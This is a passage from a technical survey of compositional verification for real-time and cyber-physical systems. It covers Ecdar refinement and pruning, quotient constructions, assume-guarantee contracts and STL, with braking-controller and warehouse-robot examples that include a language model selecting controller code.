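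By this standard, they call alternating simulation "too strong", meaning that it rejects safe replacements. Their counterexample is two small systems without clocks, P and Q, with the same two inputs and three outputs. Either can replace the other in every environment, but the two differ in the strategies they can play.

The refinement game can reject a replacement that looks the same as the original from the outside. For example, a hypothetical controller sends "prepare" and then either "soft" or "hard". The old version chooses between them as it sends "prepare", by moving to one of two locations, while the new version chooses afterwards. Both can produce "prepare, soft" or "prepare, hard", so no environment can work with one and fail with the other. In the game, however, when the attacker has the new version send "prepare", the defender must immediately choose one of the old version's two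 locations. The attacker then plays the output that location does not allow and wins.

The old version in this example isn't a valid Aalborg specification, because "prepare" leads to two locations. In a deterministic specification, each trace leads to only one state, so the defender never has to guess. If both specifications are deterministic and accept every input, comparing them step by step gives the same result as comparing their traces. The objection therefore matters most for descriptions that the Aalborg theory excludes, such as those Neumann and Giese want for components whose settings remain open until assembly.

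This exclusion gives the Aalborg group a check that always finishes, because the game has finitely many regions. Chilton and colleagues show that every nondeterministic transition system has a deterministic equivalent, but a finite automaton cannot always represent the result. Alur and Dill proved in 1994 that no algorithm can decide, for arbitrary nondeterministic timed automata, whether all behaviours of one are behaviours of the other. Chilton and colleagues concede that the Aalborg group's check is more efficient and that the group had already implemented its game algorithms.

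The 2012 version lets components stop time, so a controller that stops time at the start would refine every specification. A replacement controller that must meet a hard deadline therefore needs the 2013 version.

The dispute makes little practical difference for the braking system, because "a command 10 to 50 ms after a detection" is a deterministic description whatever happens inside the controller during that time.

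### Why pruning has to wait

Combined models grow quickly, so it would help to simplify each part before combining it with the next. Ecdar originally did this by pruning each component separately, and the *Methodologies* paper also prescribed pruning after every composition.

Goorden and colleagues found that pruning two specifications before combining them, S^Δ ∥ T^Δ, can give a different result from combining them first and then pruning, (S ∥ T)^Δ, where Δ marks a pruned specification. In their counterexample, S has an output a that leads to a state from which a hostile environment could force an error. Pruning S alone removes a, and the combination then has no behaviour left in its initial state. But T helps S avoid the error, so a remains possible if engineers combine the two before pruning.

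The brake unit with a self-test from the previous section has the same problem. If it is pruned before being combined with anything, it has to finish its test in under 10 ms instead of 20, in case a command arrives during the test. If it is first combined with a controller that never sends a command before receiving "ready", the command becomes an output of the combination. No outside environment can then send it early, so the unit may take its full 20 ms.

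The group then looked for a gentler pruning, called cooperative pruning, that would preserve the result of combining a specification with any partner, but they proved that the only such pruning removes nothing. Engineers therefore have to carry the full specifications through every composition and prune once at the end. They can still keep the models small by replacing several components with a simpler specification that their composition refines.

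### What Ecdar has checked

*Real-Time Specifications* contains the most detailed measurements of how much this replacement saves. David and colleagues modelled a timed version of Milner's scheduler, in which identical nodes pass a token around a ring. When a node receives the token, it must do a piece of work within 30 time units. It passes the token on after more than d time units, but no later than 30. The requirement is that node 0 does its work at least once every 30(N + 1) time units, where N is the number of nodes.

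Checking the whole system at once means combining all the nodes and comparing the result with the requirement. To check it in parts, the group wrote an intermediate specification SSᵢ that describes the first i nodes after node 0 as one block. SSᵢ requires the token to leave the block between i·d and 30·i time units after entering, provided it does not enter too often. Ecdar first checks that M₁, the first of these nodes, refines SS₁, then that SS₁ ∥ M₂ refines SS₂, and so on around the ring. The last step adds node 0 and compares the result with the requirement. No step combines more than one node with a summary of the nodes before it.

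These are some of the running times in seconds. The group stopped any check that took longer than 600 seconds.

| Nodes | d | By parts | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.21 | over 600 |
| 12 | 29 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 12 | 4 | 2.18 | over 600 |
| 30 | 29 | 22.05 | 3.79 |
| 30 | 4 | 56.16 | out of memory |

Checking by parts is slower than checking the whole system at d = 29, but at d = 4 it is the only method that finishes. The whole-system check's running time depends less on the number of nodes than on how many can be busy at once. A node may take 30 time units to finish its work, and if d is 20 or 29, the token can reach only one more node in that time, so at most two nodes are busy. For a ring of five nodes, the whole-system check takes 0.03 seconds at both of these values, 0.07 seconds when three nodes can be busy (d = 10), about 1.2 seconds with four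 (d = 8 or 9), and 65 seconds with five (d = 6). Each additional busy node multiplies the number of possible event orders, and the whole-system check has to consider them all.

Checking by parts requires someone to invent the intermediate specifications, and the running times don't include that work. In some runs, David and colleagues got a negative answer from the check by parts although the whole-system check succeeded, because their summaries were too coarse. After a negative answer, engineers therefore need more precise summaries to find out whether the system is faulty. The ring is also an unusually favourable case, because its identical nodes let the group write one template for SSᵢ and reuse it with different numbers. A car whose components all differ would need a separate summary at each step.

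Ecdar originally pruned each component first, but this probably did not distort these results. Every node can always either wait or produce an output, so there should have been nothing to prune.

The second case study in the same paper is a car park with an entry gate, an exit gate, a controller and a payment machine. David and colleagues turned requirements in ordinary language, such as "The gate must close within 5 seconds after a vehicle passes", into small specifications. Ecdar took 45 seconds to check consistency for the entry gate and controller alone, in a car park with up to 100,000 vehicles. The model only counts the vehicles and does not represent them individually, so the result is less impressive than it looks.

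The largest car park checked with all four components had room for 32 vehicles. Ecdar took 90 seconds to show that no car can leave without payment, and 327 seconds to show that at most 4,100 seconds pass between a vehicle entering and leaving. The second proof applies only if drivers put the entry ticket into the payment machine within an hour and use the exit ticket within five minutes. For a car park with room for 16 vehicles, the same timing check took 94 seconds.

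In *Compositional Verification of Real-Time Systems Using Ecdar*, David, Larsen and colleagues also checked a protocol that computers in a network use to elect a leader. Checking it by parts was again much faster than checking it as a whole.

All of these systems are small. A node in the ring has two clocks and a few locations, and most of the car park's specifications have at most one clock. The university has three components, and the scheduler example distributed with Ecdar has eight nodes. None of the systems has a learned component. The measurements support the claim that checking a system part by part can avoid an explosion in the number of states, at least where good summaries exist. They are weak evidence about how well this would work for a car, which has many more components and is far less regular.

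Refinement also compares one description with another, so someone still has to check the device against its description. Gundersen, Lorber and colleagues (2018), in *Effortless Fault Localisation*, used Ecdar's refinement check to generate tests that do this. Their tool makes one small change to a model, such as loosening an invariant by one time unit, and checks whether the changed model still refines the original. If it doesn't, the attacker's winning strategy shows which inputs to send, and when, to expose a device with that fault. In a case study with 140 deliberately faulty systems, the tests detected every fault. But a passed test rules out only the particular fault it was built to detect, and only if the device is deterministic.

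## The quotient: computing the requirement on a missing component

The 55 ms limit on the controller is the 100 ms allowed for the whole system minus 30 ms for the slowest detection and 15 ms for the slowest braking. Subtraction works if the components form a simple chain and each acts once. The quotient generalizes this calculation to specifications. Given a requirement T on the whole system and a specification S of the existing parts, it computes T\S, the specification of the missing part.

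Goorden and colleagues prove in their Theorem 10 that for every implementation X with the same inputs and outputs as T\S,

S ∥ X ≤ T exactly when X ≤ T\S.

So any device that satisfies the quotient will complete a system that meets the requirement. Any device that would complete such a system also satisfies the quotient. This matters to suppliers because the quotient, unlike the 55 ms limit, never excludes a design that would have worked.

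### What the missing component sees and does

The missing component receives all the inputs of T and all the outputs of S. Its outputs are the outputs of T that S doesn't produce, plus the inputs of S that are not inputs of T. The quotient exists whenever no output of S is an input of T.

In the braking system, T has the input "obstacle" and the output "brake". S is the detector combined with the brake unit, with inputs "obstacle" and "command" and outputs "detection" and "brake". The quotient therefore has the inputs "obstacle", "detection" and "brake", and the output "command".

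### The construction, rule by rule

Each state of the quotient is a pair of one state of T and one state of S, except for two special states, the universal state and the inconsistent state.

| Situation | Move in the quotient |
|---|---|
| T and S share an action and both can take it | both move |
| Only S has the action | S moves, T stays |
| Only T has the action | T moves, S stays |
| T and S can both wait d time units | both wait |
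| S cannot produce one of its outputs now | that output leads to the universal state |
| S cannot wait d time units | the wait leads to the universal state |
| S can produce an output that T also has but forbids now | that output leads to the inconsistent state |
| Universal state | every action and every delay leads back to it |
| Inconsistent state | every input leads back to it; no output or delay is possible |

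The first four rules are those of parallel composition, and they keep track of where T and S are.

The universal state covers events that S rules out. For example, S says the brake unit cannot brake 3 ms after a command, so the quotient lets the controller do anything after such an event. This doesn't affect the theorem, but it can cause harm in a car when a part stops meeting S. If a worn detector needs 35 ms instead of 30, the quotient has entered the universal state by the time the detector responds. A controller that never answers still satisfies the quotient, although a command within the next 50 ms would have made the car brake in time. Engineers who want the controller to keep issuing commands after another part has failed have to write a separate specification for that.

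The quotient enters the inconsistent state when S has done something T forbids. The controller can't block a "brake", because "brake" is one of its inputs. It can only avoid sending the command that makes the forbidden braking possible. Under the first version of the braking requirement, which allowed no braking while idle, a second command sent after the car had already braked for both obstacles could have led to the inconsistent state. Goorden and colleagues find a similar problem when they compute what their model university needs besides its administration. A publication that arrives before any grant can lead to a news article that the university's specification doesn't allow.

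No rule covers a wait that S allows and T forbids, so the quotient cannot wait either. The missing component therefore has to act before T's time limit. The finite automaton encodes this with an extra input, i_new, which leads to the inconsistent location once T's limit has passed while S could still wait. The environment chooses the inputs, so the component cannot prevent i_new.

The theorem holds because of these rules. An implementation can always wait or produce an output, and the inconsistent state can match neither, so no state of an implementation refines it. So if X refines the quotient, S can never produce a forbidden output while X is running. S and X together also cannot wait longer than T allows, because the quotient would have no matching wait.

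### The deadline for the command

Now let T be the corrected 100 ms requirement, with the clock u measuring the time since the obstacle. T has two locations and the detector and brake unit together have four, so the quotient has eight paired locations and the two special ones. The command's deadline appears as a number only after adversarial pruning, which works backwards from the errors.

Suppose T is waiting for the car to brake. An error occurs if u passes 100 while the brake unit can still wait. The brake unit's clock x measures the time since the command, so u − x is the time between the obstacle and the command. If this is 90 ms, the unit may wait until x = 15, when u is 105. The controller can't prevent this, because the unit ignores further commands while it is waiting. Every waiting state with u − x above 85 is therefore an error. A command sent after u = 85 leads straight to such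 a state, so the controller can no longer avoid an error if the brake unit is still idle after u = 85.

| Requirement T | Brake unit | What the controller still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| idle | idle or waiting | nothing |
| waiting | idle | send a command by u = 85 |
| waiting | waiting, with u − x ≤ 85 | nothing |

A command at exactly 85 ms is just early enough, because the brake unit has to brake when it reaches its limit, x = 15, which happens when u reaches 100.

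This derivation has a loophole due to Zeno behaviour, which Goorden and colleagues leave to future work. A controller could wait until u = 100 and then send infinitely many commands without letting any time pass. Because it always has another output available, it passes the formal test for independent progress, and pruning doesn't remove it. A second specification, G, closes the loophole by allowing a command only if a detection has arrived since the previous command. The implementations of the conjunction (T\S) ∧ G are exactly the devices that satisfy both T\S and G. No controller that misses the 85 ms deadline can satisfy this conjunction.

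G also excludes a controller that sends a command every 50 ms whether or not anything is on the road. The quotient by itself accepts this controller, because T requires braking after an obstacle but doesn't forbid it at other times. Any requirement missing from T is also missing from the quotient. This quotient also covers only the timing of commands; theories of contracts over values have their own quotient.

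The controller that answers in 10 to 50 ms and its faster retrained version satisfy both specifications. The engineers can write a simpler specification C, check once that C ≤ T\S, and give a supplier C instead of the ten-location automaton.

### What it costs to see less

The quotient's deadline is measured from "obstacle", but a real controller would probably receive only "detection". Theorem 10 still applies if the engineers add loops to the controller's model that ignore "obstacle" and "brake". Such a controller receives no information about how long the detector took. It could safely take 65 ms after a detection at 20 ms, but only 55 ms after one at 30 ms. If it waits for a detection before issuing a command, it therefore has to respond within 55 ms every time.

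A little more information recovers part of the difference. Suppose the detector marked each detection "early" if it took at most 25 ms and "late" otherwise:

| What the controller observes | Time it may take after the detection |
|---|---|
| the obstacle itself | 55 to 65 ms, depending on the detector |
| a detection marked early or late | 60 ms if early, 55 ms if late |
| an unmarked detection | 55 ms |

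A neural network that needs up to 58 ms would be too slow for unmarked detections. With the marks, it could handle early detections and leave late ones to a smaller, faster network. Changing what the detector sends may well be easier than making the large network 3 ms faster.

Observing "brake" also helps the controller. In the earlier example with obstacles at 0 and 21 ms, the car braked at 35 ms and the second detection came at 41 ms. A controller that observes only detections has to send another command. One that observes all three events does not, because it can determine that the car has braked since the second obstacle.

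Engineers can also compute the 55 ms limit as a quotient if they measure from the detection instead of the obstacle. Let T′ require the car to brake within 70 ms of a detection, and let S be the brake unit alone. The quotient then no longer has "obstacle" as an input, and its deadline is 70 − 15 = 55 ms after the detection. This is sound because the detector combined with T′ refines the original requirement. But the engineers have to split the 100 ms into 30 and 70 themselves, and the new quotient doesn't let the controller use the time left over when the detector takes less than 30 ms.

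### The same operation with mirrors

The Oxford group obtains the quotient from parallel composition and one further operation, the mirror. Mirroring a specification swaps its inputs with its outputs and its error state ⊥ with its timestop state ⊤. The result describes the most permissive environment that keeps the original out of error. In the notation used here, Chilton and colleagues show that

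T\S = (T^¬ ∥ S)^¬,

where ¬ marks a mirrored specification. Their definition requires T to have all the actions of S, so the designer first adds loops to the braking requirement that allow "detection" and "command" at any time. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Mirror T. "Obstacle" becomes an output and "brake" an input. The invariant u ≤ 100, which obliged the system to brake, turns into a co-invariant, so a late "brake" now causes an error.
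2. Combine the result with the detector and the brake unit. The combination reaches an error whenever the car fails to brake in time, and its only remaining input is "command".
3. Mirror the combination. "Command" becomes an output, and the other three signals become inputs. The errors become timestops, which count as broken guarantees, so the new component has to send its commands early enough to prevent them.

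The inputs and outputs are the same as in the Aalborg construction. Mirroring also makes it easier to see why the method works. The missing controller is the part of the brake unit's environment that nobody has built yet.

In their 2013 paper, Chilton and colleagues use mirroring to compute a missing scheduler for a system with a print server, a job buffer and a printer. The server stores a job in the buffer exactly 2 seconds after deciding to print it. The printer collects the job 1 to 2 seconds after it receives a "wakeup" signal, which none of the three components sends. Combining the components and tracing the errors backwards shows that the scheduler must send "wakeup" more than 1 second after the server's decision, because otherwise the printer could try to collect a job before it is in the buffer. The same calculation gives a latest time for the signal.

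The quotient's rules work only if S is deterministic. Suppose that when the car starts, the brake unit enters either a fast mode that brakes within 8 ms or a slow mode that needs up to 15 ms. A construction that treated each state separately would compute a deadline of 92 ms for the fast mode and 85 ms for the slow one, and would allow the controller to meet either one. But the controller can't detect which mode the unit is in, so it must always meet the 85 ms deadline.

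Chilton and colleagues solve this by merging all the states that the same trace can reach. If one of them is the error state, the merged state counts as an error, so the controller has to be safe in every mode it might be facing. For automata, this step relies on the fixed limit on actions per time unit, because timed automata with such a limit always have a deterministic equivalent. The Aalborg theory avoids the problem by admitting only deterministic specifications.

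### Requirements that nothing can meet

The 2012 Oxford quotient always produces an answer, even for an impossible requirement, because its components are allowed to stop time. If no command could come early enough, the result would be a controller that no supplier could build, because it would have to halt every clock before the deadline passed.

The 2013 paper therefore adds a step called realisation. It works backwards through the quotient and replaces a state with timestop if some input could lead from there to timestop, or if the component can't wait forever and has no safe output left. It repeats this until no such state remains, then returns either a specification that real components can satisfy or "unrealisable", which means that timestop has reached the initial state.

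Chilton and colleagues give an example in which only part of the quotient is unrealisable. The overall specification allows an input e to arrive as late as time 5, but the existing component needs it by time 3. Since e comes from outside, no partner can make it arrive sooner, so a partner could satisfy both only by stopping time at 3. Realisation removes that behaviour. The missing component can still send a signal f during the first 2 time units, which both specifications allow.

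If the manufacturer tightens the braking system's limit from 100 to 40 ms, a command must come within 25 ms of the obstacle appearing. The quotient alone is not empty, because a controller that sees the obstacle directly can send the command at once. But G forbids a command before the detection, which may take 30 ms. At u = 25, G may therefore still forbid the command, and the controller can then no longer rule out an error. Since an obstacle can appear at any moment, the initial idle state is also an error state, so the specification (T\S) ∧ G has no implementation.

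This result matches the arithmetic, since even with a controller that responded instantly, the car could brake as late as 45 ms after the obstacle, 5 ms over the 40 ms limit. The engineers learn this before anyone trains a network. Optimising the controller will not help until the detector and the brake unit together become more than 5 ms faster. Dropping G would make the requirement satisfiable, but it would not be a serious alternative, because even a controller that sees nothing could then meet the limit by sending a command every 25 ms.

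Solving similar games can also produce a timed shield, which corrects a controller's outputs while the system runs.

### What the 2023 paper corrected

The Aalborg group first published its quotient in 2010. Goorden and colleagues call the faults they found in the earlier definitions for automata minor mistakes, and they made four changes:

- A step is possible only if the clocks satisfy the invariant of the location it leads to. The earlier rules carried over the guards of S and T but not this condition. The new rules move the invariants into the guards and leave the paired locations without any.
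- Once S's time limit had passed, one rule sent an action that only T has to the universal state, while another let T continue normally. The quotient could therefore be nondeterministic.
- A similar overlap could send the same action to both the universal state and the inconsistent state.
- The quotient did not always have a response to the extra input i_new, so it was not input-enabled and did not count as a specification.

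The overlap between the two special states is the most worrying for safety, since one of them permits everything and the other permits nothing.

Another correction affects the pruning that follows. In 2013, Chilton and colleagues objected that the Aalborg algorithm removed too few states. If a harmful input and a safe output were possible at the same instant, the algorithm treated the component as able to produce its output first. Goorden and colleagues replaced a closed time interval with an open one, which gives the input priority and appears to settle the objection. In the earlier example of a brake unit with a self-test, the unit must now finish the test before 10 ms, the moment from which a command could do harm, whereas the old definition let it finish at exactly 10 ms.

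The group's earlier claim that the quotient of two automata equals the quotient of the transition systems they generate was also slightly wrong. The two quotients only behave alike step by step, and only after pruning.

A certification authority should be uneasy that such faults remained for thirteen years in a theory meant to rule out mistakes. The faults don't undermine the idea of a quotient, and guarding against them takes fairly little effort. Once a supplier has a model X of the controller, engineers can combine it with S and check directly that S ∥ X ≤ T. This check uses composition and refinement but not the quotient, so it would expose a controller that had passed only because the quotient was too permissive. It would not reveal that the quotient was too strict, but that error would only give the controller a few milliseconds less than it could safely have. The quotient is therefore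 best used as a design tool, with the direct check as the evidence for certification.

### Which tools compute it

Sources disagree about whether the older, closed-source Ecdar could compute quotients. UPPAAL's documentation includes quotient expressions in the grammar for Ecdar's queries. *JECDAR 0.2*, a 2019 master's thesis from Aalborg University, lists the quotient among the tool's supported features. But Goorden and colleagues write that the previous version had a few issues and did not implement the quotient. They may mean that it accepted such queries without handling them fully, but they don't explain the discrepancy.

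PyECDAR, a free program written in Python, computes quotients. According to Inria's *Differences with ECDAR*, it builds the result as an explicit model and can save it in UPPAAL's file format, whereas Ecdar constructs combined systems only during the analysis. An explicit model is useful for a missing component because the supplier needs to read the requirement.

Work on an open-source version of Ecdar began later. In *Ecdar GUI*, Bartholomæussen, Gundersen and colleagues (2018) designed a graphical editor in which users can draw compositions, conjunctions and quotients of components. The current Ecdar bundle includes a graphical interface and two engines, j-Ecdar and Reveaal. In 2023, Goorden and colleagues described the version then in development as thoroughly tested and containing all the features of the theory.

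Anyone planning to rely on a particular release should first test it on a problem with a known answer, such as the braking system. With G in place, the tool should accept a command 85 ms after the obstacle and reject one at 86 ms, and it should find no implementation when the limit drops to 40 ms.

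## Contracts that cover values as well as times

The timed quotient determines when the missing controller must send "command", but not what the command contains. A real command would carry a number, such as how hard to brake, and a command that arrives on time can still specify too little braking. A designer could split "command" into two outputs, "soft" and "hard", but a timed automaton has finitely many actions, and its clocks measure only time. An assume-guarantee contract can place conditions on any quantity, including force, distance and time.

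### Contracts as pairs of sets

In contract theory, a behaviour gives every variable of the system a value at every moment, and a component is the set of behaviours it can produce. A contract is a pair (A, G), where A is the set of behaviours that satisfy the component's assumptions about its environment and G is the set of behaviours that satisfy its guarantees. A component meets the contract if all its behaviours in A are also in G.

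The contract requires nothing outside A, so adding every behaviour outside A to G doesn't change which components meet it. A contract whose G already includes them is saturated. For saturated contracts, the operations of the timed theories become short formulas, in which ¬ marks everything outside a set:

| Operation | Assumptions | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement, S ≤ T | A_S contains A_T | G_T contains G_S |
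| Composition, S ∥ X | (A_S ∩ A_X) ∪ ¬(G_S ∩ G_X) | G_S ∩ G_X |
| Quotient, T\S | A_T ∩ G_S | (G_T ∩ A_S) ∪ ¬(A_T ∩ G_S) |

Benveniste and colleagues still listed the quotient of such contracts as unknown. In *Quotient for Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2018), Íncer Romeo, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and colleagues found the formula in the last row and proved that S ∥ X ≤ T exactly when X ≤ T\S, the same property that defines the timed quotient. Under this formula, the missing component may rely on the system's assumptions and the existing part's guarantees, but it must deliver the system's guarantees and ensure that the existing part's assumptions hold.

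### A braking command with a number in it

This example ignores time for now. Let f be the deceleration the controller requests and a the deceleration the car achieves, both in m/s². The brake unit assumes that f ≤ 8 and guarantees that a ≥ f − 1. The whole car must achieve a ≥ 5, with no assumptions.

The brake unit's saturated guarantee is "a ≥ f − 1, or f > 8". The formula then gives the controller this contract: assuming that the brake unit keeps its own contract, ensure that a ≥ 5 and f ≤ 8. Four behaviours show how it works:

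| f | a | Does the brake unit keep its contract? | Does the quotient allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 4.5 | yes | no, the car brakes too gently |
| 7 | 6 | yes | yes |
| 7 | 4 | no | yes, the brake unit is at fault |
| 9 | 9 | yes, it guarantees nothing above 8 | no, even though the car braked hard |

The controller chooses only f, so it needs a value for which every a that the brake unit's contract permits gives an allowed behaviour, which means 6 ≤ f ≤ 8. Requiring only f ≥ 6, as an engineer who thought only about the car would have done, is not enough. A controller that always requests 9 meets that requirement, but the brake unit could then do nothing without breaking its contract.

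Without saturation, both components can formally meet their contracts even though the car hasn't braked. This would happen at f = 9 and a = 0 if an engineer wrote the controller's contract by hand and let it assume a ≥ f − 1 without the exception for f > 8, because each component would have broken the other's assumption. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka, 2026) gives an exact condition for avoiding this problem in networks where each part guarantees something about its own behaviour. The condition uses a graph with an arrow from one part to another if the first could violate what the second assumes about it. The local contracts together guarantee the system requirement exactly when every guarantee implies what the neighbours assume and the arrows form no cycle. The quotient avoids the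 problem in the braking example because it uses the saturated guarantee, which still holds when f is 9.

Like its timed counterpart, this quotient stops requiring anything useful once the existing part has failed. Íncer Romeo and colleagues also define a "lower quotient", the strictest contract that still completes the system equally well. Its implementations must keep the system's guarantees even if the existing part fails. Here the component would have to achieve a ≥ 5 by itself, so it would in effect be a second brake.

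### Signal Temporal Logic

Signal Temporal Logic (STL) is a language for conditions on quantities that change over time. Its simplest statements compare current values, as in f ≤ 8. "And", "or" and "not" combine them, and the operators "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until" add time, each with an interval in which it applies. With times in milliseconds, the controller's requirement becomes

□(detection → ◇[0,55] (6 ≤ f ≤ 8)) ∧ □(f ≤ 8).

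After every detection, the controller must request a value between 6 and 8 within 55 ms, and it may never request more than 8. STL formulas also have a robustness, which measures how far a behaviour is from violating them. For example, if the requested value f never exceeds 7.5, the controller stays within the limit of 8 by a margin of at least 0.5.

The quotient of two STL contracts is also an STL contract. Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026) point out in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* that the quotient's formula uses only intersection, union and complement, which correspond to "and", "or" and "not". A program can therefore write the quotient by substitution, without solving a game. Checking a component against the result is the harder step.

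### What a program can decide

Checking refinement between contracts requires deciding whether one formula implies another. *STLSat* (Zamponi, Lammel and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that φ implies ψ exactly when no signal satisfies φ but not ψ. An algorithm can always decide this if time advances in discrete steps, the intervals are bounded and the conditions are linear. The problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the length of the formulas. Deciding whether a timed automaton accepts any behaviour needs only polynomial memory, because that problem is PSPACE-complete, according to *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024).

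A model with discrete steps doesn't describe what happens between samples. Covering that time requires a model in which a car's speed and position change continuously, such as a hybrid automaton. No algorithm can decide, for every hybrid automaton, which states it can reach. Yu, Lee and Bae (2026) therefore check STL properties of such systems only up to a chosen robustness threshold in *Unfolding Continuous Time*. Timed automata avoid this problem because their only continuous variables are clocks, which all advance at the same constant rate.

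The checkers can contain errors too. The procedure in *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) skips time steps to save work. Zamponi and colleagues, two of whom had worked on it, found that it accepts some contradictory requirements. In their example, p and q can't both hold. At every step from 0 to 5, p must hold either at that step or two steps later, and q must hold from step 3 to step 5. At step 3, q rules out p, so p must hold at step 5, where q rules it out again. The procedure jumped from step 3 to step 5 and moved the requirement for p to step 7. In a refinement check, this error would reject a good component, which is at least a safe mistake. In a consistency check, it would approve a requirement that nothing can meet.

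STL also doesn't record whether a component or its environment controls a variable, or what information the component has when it acts. Solving the game in the Aalborg theory shows whether some component can satisfy a specification whatever inputs arrive. An STL contract can be satisfiable even if no component can implement it, because choosing the right outputs may require knowing future inputs.

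### Removing what the component cannot see

The step from the quotient to 6 ≤ f ≤ 8 removed the variable a, which the controller doesn't choose. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that automates this step for linear inequalities. In one example, a system receives an input i ≤ 1 and must output at most 2i + 1. Its first part turns i into a value o of at most 2i. The program returns a contract for the second part without i, which requires an output of at most o + 1, assuming o ≤ 2. For i = 0.5, the first part produces at most 1 and the second at most 2, which is the system's limit.

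Pacti may return something stricter than the exact quotient, which is still sound.

Incer and colleagues also computed a requirement for a learned component, the object detector of a car approaching a crosswalk. The detector must recognise about 96% of pedestrians at a distance of 1 unit, and the required share falls to 60% further away. They propose comparing these figures with the detector's results on a test set, which is reliable only to the extent that the test set represents conditions on the road.

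These contracts do not include time. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, October 2026) extended Pacti to GR(1), a restricted temporal logic in which time advances in steps. A GR(1) contract lists conditions that hold at the start, conditions that always hold and conditions that recur forever.

Removing a variable exactly can produce a condition outside GR(1). Suppose a hidden signal p is true infinitely often, and p and s must be true together infinitely often. To guarantee this for every such p, s must eventually become true and stay true, which GR(1) cannot express. The new procedures therefore approximate the condition, always conservatively.

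The main example is an emergency-braking system with one-second steps. A supervisor commands a speed u, the vehicle's next speed is within 0.5 m/s of u, and the vehicle must still be at least 1 m from an obstacle after the next second. Without a reading of the vehicle's speed, the supervisor must satisfy u ≤ d − 1.5, where d is the distance to the obstacle in metres. At 5 m, it may command up to 3.5 m/s. The vehicle then moves at no more than 4 m/s, so it is still at least 1 m from the obstacle a second later.

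Composing the existing supervisor with the vehicle also exposed a mismatch. Between 15 and 20 m from an obstacle, the supervisor could command less than 2 m/s in its "moving" mode, but the vehicle assumes at least 2 m/s in that mode. Pacti turned this into a condition on the environment that neither contract had stated. Pacti took 0.93 seconds to compute this composition, another that adds a distance predictor, and the quotient.

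The tradeoff is lower precision. Narter and colleagues checked 16,000 results on small random problems against the exact answers and found none unsound. But on the nontrivial problems, the kind of elimination that makes a quotient stricter was exact only 35.3% of the time. In one of their examples, the procedure returns "false", a requirement nothing can meet, although the exact answer is satisfiable. So, unlike with the timed quotient, engineers can't conclude that no possible component exists just because Pacti finds none.

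Millisecond deadlines would also be slow to process in this form. The computation time depends on the number of variables to remove multiplied by the number of steps the formulas span. On one family of true-or-false problems spanning two steps, removing six variables took 27 seconds and removing eight took over 600 seconds. A 55 ms deadline in 1 ms steps spans 56 steps. Conditions on real numbers were much faster to process in the tests, and a counter variable could shorten the formulas, so the computation time may not be a fundamental obstacle.

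### A requirement for a warehouse robot's controller

Damera and colleagues tried out the quotient on a robot in NVIDIA's simulator Isaac Sim. The robot has to drive 12 m to a dock within 90 seconds, never exceed 0.5 m/s and stay at least 0.40 m from a worker who crosses its path. Every component is fixed except the local controller. About 20 times a second, the controller reads the planned path, the robot's estimated position and the reported positions of people, and outputs a speed and a turning rate. Its neighbours have contracts of their own:

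| Neighbour | Assumption about the controller | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | turns at 0.8 rad/s or less while a person is in view | reports are at most 0.40 s old and overstate the distance to a person by at most 0.30 m |
| Localisation | turned at 1.0 rad/s or less during the 2 s before every stop | position is correct to within 0.05 m at rest |
| Drive | turns at 1.0 rad/s or less | movement follows the commands within stated tolerances |

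A requirement that describes only the robot's mission leaves out the assumptions of the neighbouring components. A controller that spins at 1.2 rad/s and then stands still before docking passed every test of the mission-only requirement, because those tests used simulated neighbours that were always exact. With the real localisation software, the fast turn violated that component's assumption. In 9 of 9 episodes the robot stopped 0.26 m from the dock and reported that it had arrived. The computed requirement includes the neighbours' assumptions as obligations, so it rules this controller out.

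Damera and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any permitted situation in which a neighbour is imperfect but keeps its contract and the mission fails, some component meets the mission-only requirement and still produces that failure in the assembled system. No number of tests with perfect stand-ins can detect the failure, because it never occurs among perfect neighbours.

The localisation row also shows why a satisfiable contract may be hard to implement. A controller that has just turned quickly and now has to stop for a worker cannot undo the turn. The researchers' reference controller avoids this problem by never turning faster than 0.8 rad/s.

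The exact quotient contains the true distance to the worker, but the controller receives only a reported distance. The researchers therefore wrote a stricter requirement and used a program to check, on finite sets of sample cases, that this requirement refines the quotient. The reported distance must be at least 0.74 m, plus the distance the robot may have moved since the observation, plus 1.5 m for every second until the next control step. At full speed, with a report 0.40 s old and 0.05 s to the next step, the minimum is about 1.64 m. Most of the difference from 0.40 m is due to the age of the report.

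### Three briefs for a language model

Damera and colleagues used a 27-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen 3.8 as the controller, under three separate briefs. One brief was the stricter requirement derived from the quotient, another was the mission-only requirement, and the third described the task in ordinary language, including every neighbour's limits.

Under each brief, the model had up to six attempts to write a whole controller, then up to six to write a governor, a smaller program that corrects the commands of the robot's existing route follower. None of this code passed the tests for its brief, so the model instead picked a governor from a menu of 384. The live controller results are therefore about designs the model selected.

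The tests used 482 simulated scenarios. For the derived and ordinary-language briefs, the neighbours performed at the limits of their contracts. Of the 384 governors, 12 passed under the derived requirement, and all 12 met the system requirement with the neighbours at those limits. Under the mission-only requirement, 112 passed, but 88 of those failed to meet the system requirement at the same limits.

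The model's first choice under the mission-only brief happened to be a safe one. The researchers asked it 20 more times, got three unsafe choices and ran the first of them live. This makes four deliveries, one each for the derived and ordinary-language briefs and two for the mission-only brief:

| Delivery | Violations in standard episodes | Violations in the difficult setting | Closest approach to the worker |
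|---|---|---|---|
| Derived requirement | 0 of 30 | 0 of 4 | 1.42 m |
| Mission only, first choice | 0 of 30 | not run | 1.57 m |
| Mission only, unsafe choice | 0 of 30 | 6 of 22 | 0.14 m |
| Ordinary language | 0 of 30 | not run | 1.22 m |

All four had a violation rate of zero in ordinary conditions. The researchers then searched for a setting, still within the neighbours' contracts, in which the unsafe choice would fail. It violated the system requirement in 27% of episodes there, a rate that applies only to that setting. The derived delivery had no violations in four episodes, but this alone is weak evidence, since a controller that failed 27% of the time would have about a 28% chance of completing four independent episodes without a violation. Its distance of more than 1.4 m from the worker is stronger evidence.

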